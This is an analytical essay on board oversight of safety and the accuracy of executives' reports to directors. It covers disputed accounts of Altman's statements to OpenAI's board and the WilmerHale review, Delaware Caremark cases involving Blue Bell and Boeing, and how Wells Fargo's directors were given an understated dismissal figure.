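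She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. An executive can believe both that her boss misled her and that his sudden removal would wreck the company. Employees saw only her support for Altman and had no way of knowing that the interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence against him.

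The missing approvals of 2022 would have been a better example to publish. The directors had learned of them from documents, so they could have described the episode in a sentence without exposing Murati. They said so little because they were following legal advice. More detail might not have changed many minds, either. An investor had suspended a deal that would have let employees sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation, and suggested the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned.

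The directors also alarmed the executives they needed to persuade. Sutskever testified that the executive team warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

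### Who controlled the WilmerHale review

The departing directors insisted on an investigation. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard University, joined D'Angelo on the new board. Altman told staff that all three would oversee "an independent review of recent events". In a December 8 update, which OpenAI published with Altman's message, Taylor said that he and Summers made up the committee in charge. No member of the old board helped to run the review. Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale.

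Altman had influenced who would join OpenAI's new board. At the trial, Molo presented text messages in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed appointments that would suit all of them, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. In one message to Nadella, Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Altman testified that he had needed reassurances before returning, and that the old board had ultimately made the appointments.

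The committee had some claim to independence, because both men joined the board only after the dismissal and so had no past oversight to defend. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either of them, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Still, Altman was the main subject of the review, and he had proposed the person who would lead the committee receiving its findings.

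### What WilmerHale found

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review. WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. It examined the management and governance issues that had been brought to the old board, as well as others that WilmerHale identified.

The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

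WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirmed that the directors had given their real reason for dismissing Altman, but the summary contains no finding on whether they were right that he had not been candid. It doesn't mention the DSB, GPT-4 Turbo or the test in India.

WilmerHale's best-known finding was that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Taylor later cited this finding against Toner, but it is compatible with her allegation, because a director can consider a product reasonably safe and still dismiss a chief executive whose word on safety reviews is unreliable. Murati drew a similar distinction when she described her criticism of Altman, including the DSB episode, as "completely management related".

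Some participants thought the review was too narrow. Six people close to it told reporters that it seemed designed to limit transparency. An employee said the investigators wanted to know about the days around the dismissal, not "the history of his integrity". Others held back because they doubted the investigators would protect their anonymity. Some of the lawyers involved replied that the review had been "independent, careful, comprehensive", and Taylor called it "thorough and independent".

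With the summary, OpenAI announced several governance changes, including a new anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. This was probably the hotline that its spokesperson mentioned to The New York Times that June. If so, it did not yet exist when an employee told McCauley about the test in India.

### A review with no written report

WilmerHale delivered its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Outsiders at first assumed that OpenAI was withholding a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had released only a summary. Two years later, people involved in the investigation told reporters that nobody had written a report. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it describes briefings to the committee and never mentions a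 written report. Taylor said that, because of the briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report".

Companies sometimes avoid written findings because an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain them. One person close to the inquiry said that Taylor's and Summers's personal lawyers had advised against a written report. That may have been sound advice for the two men, but without a report, OpenAI's later directors had no record to consult. Uber's board, by contrast, had an outside firm investigate the company in 2017, and the firm published a thirteen-page summary.

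Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board on the day it announced the outcome. They could read the public summary and ask Taylor and Summers what the lawyers had said. Altman told reporters he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Summers resigned from the board in November 2025. If the anonymous accounts are right, that left Taylor as the only director who had heard the findings from the lawyers.

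A director who wanted to verify those findings would have had to repeat the review from the original evidence. WilmerHale presumably kept interview notes, and OpenAI could produce the messages between Murati and Kwon and ask for the DSB's file on GPT-4 Turbo. Without a written report, later directors depended on Taylor's account of WilmerHale's work, much as the old board had depended on Altman's account of the DSB's work.

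A confidential report could have prevented this. For each disputed statement, it would have set out what Altman said and to whom, what the documents showed, how he explained it, and whether the lawyers thought it accurate. The directors who later set up and joined the board's safety committee could have used the report to decide which of management's assurances needed a second source. Some board members have told reporters that continuing questions about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

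### The testimony in 2026

Musk's lawsuit gave the former directors their first chance to describe these events to a court. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains that Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The accuracy of reports to the board was a side issue, relevant mainly to Altman's credibility and to whether the nonprofit board really controlled the business. When Molo tried to introduce testimony about catastrophic risk, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

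Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said this had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch made "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

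McCauley's video deposition went beyond single incidents. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. That claim was secondhand and needs examples. If it was accurate, though, directors who doubted Altman could not have solved the problem by questioning his deputies.

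Molo asked David Schizer, the governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. He also considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far.

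Murati testified that the DSB did review the model, which undercuts half of what Molo asked Schizer to assume. Schizer's opinion about the false statement could still apply, but only if Altman knew the statement was false. A lawyer for Microsoft argued that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he didn't need that knowledge to judge what a nonprofit's board must do, which seems right, since a director can ask whether a required review took place without being able to conduct one.

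Altman rejected the description of himself as dishonest. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. He denied lying to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with.

Altman's answers were general, and so were many of the questions. Molo went through a list of people who had called Altman a liar, some of them from a company he ran before OpenAI, and Altman asked him to cite specific testimony. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted Molo to move on. Such questioning may affect how much a jury trusts a witness, but it cannot establish what Kwon told Altman about the DSB. Someone would have to ask Altman which lawyer he had spoken to, when, and exactly what was said.

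### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint because he had missed the three-year deadline. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so the final decision was the judge's. She accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

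The verdict did not address the reports to OpenAI's board. Jurors did not have to choose between Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation and Altman's general denials, or decide whether the old directors had good reason to distrust him. A ruling on the merits might not have resolved these questions either, because the claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a jury could have decided both without determining what Altman told Murati or the board about the DSB.

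## Boeing and Blue Bell: boards that received no regular safety reports

Most of what outsiders know about the reports to OpenAI's board comes from testimony and from reporters' sources. Better records exist for Boeing and the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, two companies whose products killed people. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books. Shareholders of both companies used this right to obtain board minutes and internal papers before they sued the directors, so outsiders can compare what managers knew on a given date with what the board discussed.

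These shareholders said that directors had arranged no regular safety reports and heard only what managers chose to mention. That failure is more basic than the one in Toner's account of OpenAI, in which directors received inaccurate information about safety processes.

Neither case reached a trial. The judges decided only whether the suits could go ahead, and at that stage a judge accepts the shareholders' specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The accounts of what both boards did are therefore allegations, though company documents support many of them.

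### The oversight duty

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Chancellor William Allen took a stricter view in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. His opinion required directors, even without cause for suspicion, to judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system would bring them the right information in time "as a matter of ordinary operations".

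Directors can breach the Caremark duty by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring serious warnings ("red flags"). Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who make an honest but poor attempt are not liable. Judges have called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

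Directors can decide how much detail they need to meet this duty. Courts apply it much more firmly to legal compliance than to ordinary business risk, because they do not want to second-guess commercial decisions that turned out badly. Food and aircraft makers must meet safety regulations, but the DSB's reviews came from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, so a Delaware court might well have treated a skipped review in 2022 as a business risk. Newer AI statutes have since turned some voluntary safety promises into legal obligations.

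### Blue Bell: the listeria tests and the minutes

Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, so food safety was the main legal risk for its board to oversee. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, set out what managers knew and what the board minutes contained.

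| Date | What managers had received | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two laboratory reports of listeria in samples from the Oklahoma plant | No discussion of listeria on January 29 |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | Brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
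| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, which reached ten for the year | A statement that an outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 13–21, 2015 | Notice that Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and positive swabs at the Texas plant | No discussion of listeria on February 19 |
| February 23–25, 2015 | A limited recall of products | The first recorded discussion of the problem, on February 25 |

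Inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. After the first recall, the directors left the response to management. In late March, with a second recall under way, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Blue Bell recalled all its products on April 20. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died.

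This could happen without anyone lying to the directors. The sanitation audit may have gone well, but it was the only food safety news recorded in the minutes before the recall. A director who heard it would reasonably have become more confident in the plants during a year in which managers received ten positive listeria tests. If the board had required its papers to include every positive test, a manager would have had to break a rule to leave any out.

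A lower court had dismissed the suit. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections, and that managers briefed the board on operations. In its view, the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not enough under Caremark.

Strine and the other justices disagreed. They said the manual and inspections showed at most that managers were following some of the rules for food makers, not that the directors had tried to keep themselves informed. Managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting, so if that were enough, no board could fail the test. On this reasoning, a company can have a working safety process without any safety reporting to its board. The justices let the suit continue, and the parties later settled.

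### Boeing: the months between the crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, described the ruling as a reminder that boards must oversee "mission critical" product safety. The shareholders alleged that before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. They said safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and no protocol required managers to report on it.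 They also said Boeing's internal safety review process had no link to the board, and employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors. According to JD Supra, they also alleged that the board had a "misplaced focus on rapid production".

After the Lion Air crash, the directors relied mainly on Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, for information, and he assured them that the plane was safe. They held their first call about the crash on November 23, more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. According to the shareholders, the directors treated the crash mostly as a legal and reputational problem. In February 2019 they put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs. They did not discuss grounding the plane until after the second crash.

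By mid-November, newspapers were reporting that pilots had not known about the new software. A director could have asked to see the safety analysis behind it, or asked who had decided that one sensor was enough. Neither request required engineering expertise, and the answers would have come from documents that Muilenburg had not written for the board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also let the plane keep flying between the crashes, and directors without technical training might reasonably have hesitated to overrule it. But they could have started an inquiry without grounding any aircraft.

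Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both breaches of the Caremark duty. They alleged that the board had no system for hearing about safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it then failed to treat the crash as a red flag. JD Supra reports that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability if the allegations were true.

### The settlement and the door plug

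The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and for changes to how the company was run. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) lists these changes, including an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and an internal safety organisation that reports to both that committee and the chief engineer. Boeing also agreed to give the board extensive safety reports, to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the posts of chief executive and chairman.

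In the same opinion, the court decided a new suit about an accident in January 2024. An Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing out of Portland when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair faulty rivets beside it. They then closed it without putting the bolts back, did not record the removal, and did no quality inspection.

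By then, Boeing's directors were receiving a lot of information about safety. The subject came up at every board meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its papers covered recent incidents, repairs to earlier defects and tools left inside aircraft. In contrast to the optional call in 2018, the committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more the following week. Some of its members also planned to join an inspection of the factory.

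Some of the reports included bad news. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have finished a manufacturing step, and they sometimes do so incorrectly. According to the audit committee's 2023 compliance report, the rate of improper stamping had held steady since 2021 despite new training and other measures. Directors therefore knew that some of the factory's records of completed work were wrong and that management had not yet fixed the problem.

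Boeing's directors knew less about missing records of removed parts, the failure behind the accident. The FAA had issued Boeing numerous formal or informal actions about its policy on removals since 2019, according to a later plea agreement. The 2022 and 2023 compliance reports mentioned investigation letters and other actions from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what those actions were about. A summary like this can be accurate but too general for a director to act on. Directors might have noticed that the same problem kept returning if the reports had listed each FAA action, its subject and whether Boeing had resolved it.

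Better reports would probably not have revealed the error on this aircraft, because nobody had recorded the removal and nothing in the plane's paperwork would have prompted anyone to check the bolts. As with Microsoft's test in India, only comparing the records with the product would have revealed the gap.

The evidence on employees' willingness to speak up is also mixed. A committee paper in December 2023 reported fewer submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, than in 2022. That could mean fewer problems or more fear. In February 2024 an expert panel that the FAA had convened under a 2020 law found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also concluded that employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf could still face retaliation, even though a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for it. These findings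 gave directors reason to worry that employees were afraid to report problems. The panel began its work before the door-plug accident, so its findings were not a reaction to it.

An FAA audit after the accident identified 97 alleged cases of manufacturing noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, described the production errors as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues".

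The accident shows that a board can meet often, include experts and read candid reports while basic procedures break down in the factory. The reforms gave directors much more of the information managers had, but managers did not know about the missing bolts either. One accident can't show that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many others they prevented.

### Why the second Boeing suit failed

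Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the shareholders' theory that a company that misbehaves, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports that directors had received over three years, and argued that dozens of those reports were red flags.

Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. A red flag must warn directors of illegality or serious harm so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith, and it must concern the kind of failure that later happened. Zurn considered these reports "yellow flags" at most. Many described business risks such as an inexperienced workforce. Others described problems that managers were already working on, including the stamping, or had nothing to do with the door plug.

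The opinion also defends this approach on practical grounds, because directors would be safer receiving fewer reports if every report of a problem could later count against them. Zurn agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is."

The outcome leaves directors with little to fear if they have a reporting system and pay attention to it. Yim, Cohen and colleagues express a similar view in the title of *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Separate federal claims that Boeing's directors misled investors had survived a motion to dismiss in 2024.

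### When officers keep directors in the dark

The Caremark cases began as a check on directors, which seems unfair if an executive has misled them. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the Caremark duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company from day to day, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge, Travis Laster, reasoned that directors can get information in time only if officers gather it and pass it on.

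Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers must report credible warnings upward when those warnings fall within their areas of responsibility. For example, a head of human resources must report warnings about harassment and a chief safety officer must report warnings about safety, while a chief executive's responsibility covers the whole company.

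Officers, like directors, breach this duty only by acting in bad faith, so the executive's state of mind is decisive. A claim against Altman would be much stronger if he told the directors that the DSB had approved fine-tuning, knowing that it had not, than if he had misunderstood the panel's decision.

Simpson Thacher (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit on March 1, five weeks after announcing the new duty, and held that the shareholders had stated no claim against the directors over the red flags. The claim against the officer then failed as well, because such a claim belongs to the company, and shareholders can bring it only if they show that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue.

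Loyalty to an executive can be enough to cast doubt on whether a director can decide fairly about suing that executive. At Blue Bell, the justices had this doubt about the director W.J. Rankin and Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981, Rankin had risen to chief financial officer, and the Kruse family had led a fundraising campaign to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted against letting Kruse remain both chief executive and chairman, though most of the other directors gave way after Kruse threatened to resign. But the justices considered suing a friend much harder than voting against him.

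Directors who were deceived have substantial protection. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records and its officers' reports. In *Marchand*, Strine cites an earlier case, *Desimone v. Barrows*, in which managers deliberately hid the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. The court dismissed the oversight claim against the directors because the company did have oversight, even though managers had deceived the committee.

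Directors' protection from liability when they rely on a report depends on good faith, so it should weaken once a director has reason to doubt the person reporting. Before the December 2022 meeting, an OpenAI director could reasonably have accepted Altman's word on an approval. After Toner saw the documents, accepting his next assurance without checking would have been harder to defend. No court has applied the rule to those facts, and a nonprofit like OpenAI's has no shareholders to bring the claim. Directors who rely in good faith on a false report may escape liability, but the product is no safer and they know no more about its safeguards than before. Wells Fargo's directors, for instance, received wrong figures even though the bank had an internal audit department.

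### Whether the duty rewards paperwork

Critics can object that Caremark encourages boards to produce evidence of oversight more than oversight itself. Lawyers' advice to their clients gives this objection some support. After the 2021 ruling, Weil Gotshal stressed that companies should document safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders. After the 2026 ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommended recording, at the time, how the board engaged with the risks it heard about. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, likewise recommend using detailed records of a board's engagement to defend against oversight claims. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, so their enthusiasm for the ruling is unsurprising, but the advice follows from what the court did.

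The legal test is also about effort. In *Marchand*, the justices said they were examining only whether the directors had tried to set up a board reporting system, not how effective it had been. A committee that meets every month and hears polished but inaccurate reports would probably pass. In the second Boeing ruling, directors were better protected because they had not learned from the compliance reports what the FAA's actions were about. A more specific report would have been more useful for safety, but it would have increased the directors' legal risk, at least if they had then done nothing.

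But the paperwork has consequences. Once a positive listeria test appears in a board's papers, neither the directors nor the manager who would have preferred not to mention it can later claim they didn't know about it. Directors who deliberately kept reports vague to protect themselves would be acting in bad faith, which their duty of oversight forbids. Records also let outsiders check a board's account of itself. At Blue Bell, the manual and the audits looked reassuring until shareholders read the minutes.

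On balance, directors' legal duty of oversight works well when a board receives no safety reports, but less well when the reports it receives are false. The duty gives directors a strong reason to have a committee, a schedule and a rule about what managers must report, but much less reason to test whether the reports are true, because directors can usually rely on their officers until something makes them suspicious. A board that wants accurate reports has to ask for more than the law requires, such as routine spot checks.

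## Wells Fargo: a board given wrong figures despite an internal audit department

The American bank Wells Fargo had the committees and reporting lines that Boeing and Blue Bell allegedly lacked. Its board had a risk committee and an audit committee, its divisions had their own risk officers, and its chief auditor reported directly to the chair of the audit committee. In May 2015 the risk committee asked how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct. Executives reported 230 over two years, but the bank's investigators had counted 2,522 in the same period.

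Employees in the Community Bank, the division that ran more than 6,000 branches, were under pressure to meet sales goals and opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. After the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, four independent directors investigated with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's 110-page *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) lets outsiders trace a wrong figure from the first draft to the boardroom, whereas WilmerHale's review at OpenAI left no written report.

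The directors were investigating events in which they had taken part. The California State Assembly noted that the four investigating directors included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that they had largely ignored the board's own role. According to *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), the shareholder adviser ISS recommended voting out all twelve continuing directors. The directors conceded some failings, including not insisting on more detailed plans from management. Their account of what they understood at the time rests mainly on their own word. The dismissal figures are more reliable, because they come from the bank's investigators and emails show how the drafts changed.

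### How 2,522 became 230

On May 4, 2015, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices. Hernandez asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and sales practices more broadly. John Stumpf, the chief executive, read a draft and told the Community Bank's team to add the number and percentage of employees dismissed. A revised draft stated that about 1% of branch-network employees had lost their jobs for sales violations in 2013 and 2014.

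A lawyer questioned the basis for the 1% figure, and someone deleted it during a call between the division and the legal team. None of the participants whom Shearman & Sterling interviewed could remember why. Judging from emails, the most likely explanation is that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, argued that the figure was unreliable, and that Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the division, backed her. The head of Internal Investigations, which looked into employee misconduct, had defended the data. His department had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

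Russ Anderson's point had slight merit, since the bank later put the 2014 figure at 1,327. But a footnote could have explained the uncertainty of 34 people, which did not justify leaving out a total of more than 2,500.

On May 19 the committee heard instead that 230 employees had lost their jobs because of an investigation that began in Southern California and expanded to other regions. The number may well have been correct for that investigation, which covered only certain kinds of misconduct and used a high threshold, such as 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. The figure was about one-eleventh of the total the committee had asked for. Several directors said they left believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

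Executives also assured the committee that the bank's controls had been effective in detecting misconduct. In 70% of the 230 cases, employees had changed customers' phone numbers, mainly to stop the bank's quality surveyors from reaching those customers. These employees had been disabling one of the controls. Catching them showed that the bank's monitoring could detect some misconduct, but it didn't show how much went undetected.

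The directors were already sceptical of Tolstedt and harshly criticised the presentation. But they also heard from David Julian, the chief auditor, who should have been an independent source. According to the company secretary's handwritten notes of the meeting, cited in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Julian said that several audits over the previous 18 months had found nothing systemic. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks and issued the decision, found this misleading because none of the bank's 2014 audits had covered sales misconduct in branches. The audits Julian had cited to the audit committee dealt with telephone and online sales.

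In February 2016, when directors set executives' pay for the previous year, they still thought the bank had dismissed around 230 people. That May, the audit committee received accurate annual totals of 1,327 dismissals for 2014 and 960 for 2015. The full board learned only on September 8, 2016, from a settlement with a federal consumer regulator, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since the start of 2011.

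### Where the information stopped

Many senior executives had known the approximate total for years. Stumpf knew by late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations. In April 2014 Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, and Hope Hardison, the head of human resources, heard the same figure at a meeting of the management committee on risk. Both were alarmed and said so. Thirteen months later, the directors were given a figure of 230 dismissals. They had not previously known of any large-scale dismissals.

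The bank's structure helped keep the figure from the board. Wells Fargo let its divisions run themselves, under the motto "run it like you own it". Russ Anderson reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to Loughlin, who could question the division but not give it orders. The division's human resources staff, who also reported to Tolstedt, had much of the evidence in their records, but nobody had compiled it.

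Executives also defined the problem too narrowly. They called it "gaming", meaning that employees were cheating the bank's bonus scheme, and assumed that customers lost nothing unless they paid a fee. Until the 2015 lawsuit, they had not recognised that customers could incur fees when employees moved money into a new account to make it look used, which was a common practice. Papers for the audit committee mentioned sales violations in most quarters, but grouped them with matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud.

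The same framing made the 1% figure seem reassuring. Stumpf took it to mean that 99% of employees were behaving properly, but it included only those the bank had caught. It was also an annual rate, so the share of people dismissed over several years would be higher.

A manager in Internal Investigations had described the problem more accurately in 2004. He reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. He recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The chief auditor at the time received the report, but a task force left the report's content out of a later memo to Tolstedt. The bank kept the goals for another twelve years.

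Tolstedt controlled much of what people outside her division could learn. After Lisa Stevens, a regional executive, discussed sales pressure with Loughlin in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Russ Anderson challenged the wording of investigators' reports to the audit committee and preferred to describe the current state of the problem orally rather than on slides that regulators might read. The directors thought the two women had probably wanted the freedom to fix the problem in their own way, rather than to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyer's advice.

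Hiring more risk staff did not correct the board's figure for dismissals. In February 2016, Loughlin told the risk committee that the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk, but directors still believed that it had dismissed about 230 employees.

### What the auditors tested

In December 2013 the auditors examined the team that handled allegations of sales misconduct and rated it "Effective" because it identified and investigated violations and the bank dismissed the employees responsible. But allegations peaked at 1,469 that quarter, up from 288 in the second quarter of 2007. The team could handle every allegation properly even as misconduct increased.

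Auditors can read a policy to confirm that a control exists and follow a sample of cases to check whether staff carry it out, but neither test shows whether the control prevents the harm. To test this, the bank's auditors could have picked recently opened accounts at random and asked the customers whether they had authorised them. If, hypothetically, one account in 100 were unauthorised, a sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. After the scandal, the bank began emailing customers to confirm that they had authorised their new accounts.

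The auditors often did not carry out such a test. In 2012 they reviewed the pay plans for branch employees and concluded that measures of service and quality adequately balanced the sales incentives. They relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers about how the plans affected them. Until 2014 they also relied on the Community Bank's own quality reviewers to inspect branches.

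Internal auditors told Shearman & Sterling that finding the root causes of misconduct was the division's job, because its managers knew the business better. That arrangement is reasonable if managers want to find the cause, but the most likely cause here was the sales goals, which Tolstedt was determined to keep.

The bank already had a useful warning sign. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial amount fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers may leave an account empty for innocent reasons, but the decline suggested that branches were selling accounts people did not want. The measure became less reliable once employees needed funded accounts to earn sales credit, because some employees themselves moved money into the accounts.

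### The audit that left out sales practices

In 2015 the auditors planned to examine how branches opened accounts. According to the OCC, this was the only audit planned between 2014 and 2016 that would have directly covered sales misconduct in branches. The audit committee learned in July 2015 that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices".

In October Paul McLinko, the audit director responsible for the Community Bank, approved removing sales practices from the audit. The committee's papers in November and the following February still repeated the July description. McLinko did not tell Julian about the change until March 2016. Later papers described the audit's focus as account opening, without mentioning that the auditors had dropped sales practices.

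The audit department had therefore given directors an inaccurate report about its own checks. If Julian did not know about the change before March, as he testified, he passed on the error unknowingly, much as Murati might have done if she had accepted Altman's word on GPT-4 Turbo. A director could have found the omission by comparing the original plan with the finished audit.

Also in October 2015, the auditors concluded internally that the bank's management of sales risks needed improvement. Julian did not pass this on. He first reported a poor rating to the board in May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

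### The regulator's cases

The OCC charged Julian, McLinko and Russ Anderson in January 2020. An administrative judge held a 38-day hearing, and Michael Hsu, the head of the agency, issued final decisions in January 2025. He found that Julian and McLinko had recklessly failed both to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and to report what they knew. He fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million.

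He also found that McLinko had not stayed independent of the division he audited. McLinko had told his team that he wanted its leaders to "consider us more of a partner verses an auditor". He had promised Tolstedt and Russ Anderson that they would see no surprises in reports to board committees. The final version of one audit report included edits that Russ Anderson had made to the draft.

A 2016 memo on executive pay for the board's human resources committee rated the Community Bank's leaders satisfactory on sales risks and recommended cutting Russ Anderson's pay by only $9,100. Julian also failed to tell the group preparing the memo about three adverse findings he knew of, including the auditors' own rating.

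Julian and McLinko argued that they had met the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, and their expert witnesses agreed. Hsu held them to the OCC's more demanding rules for banks. Julian also said that his department had monitored the division by reviewing its reports and committees, and that this was appropriate while the bank was changing its controls. But McLinko acknowledged that such monitoring did not test the controls and so could not show whether they worked.

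McLinko's expert placed most of the responsibility on the managers below McLinko or on Julian above him. Hsu replied that this would leave McLinko responsible for almost nothing. Both auditors also argued that directors already knew about the misconduct, and that reporting it again would obscure more important warnings. Too many warnings can overwhelm a board, as Boeing's lawyers argued, but these directors did not even know how many people the bank had dismissed.

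The OCC (2025) announced findings that Russ Anderson had persistently downplayed the misconduct and had given its examiners false, incomplete or misleading information in 2015. Hsu fined her $10 million and banned her from banking. Like the auditors, she had argued that failures to act could not amount to a pattern of misconduct, and that the OCC had to prove her conduct had directly caused the bank's losses. She filed a *Petition for Review* (2025) with a federal appeals court the day after the decision.

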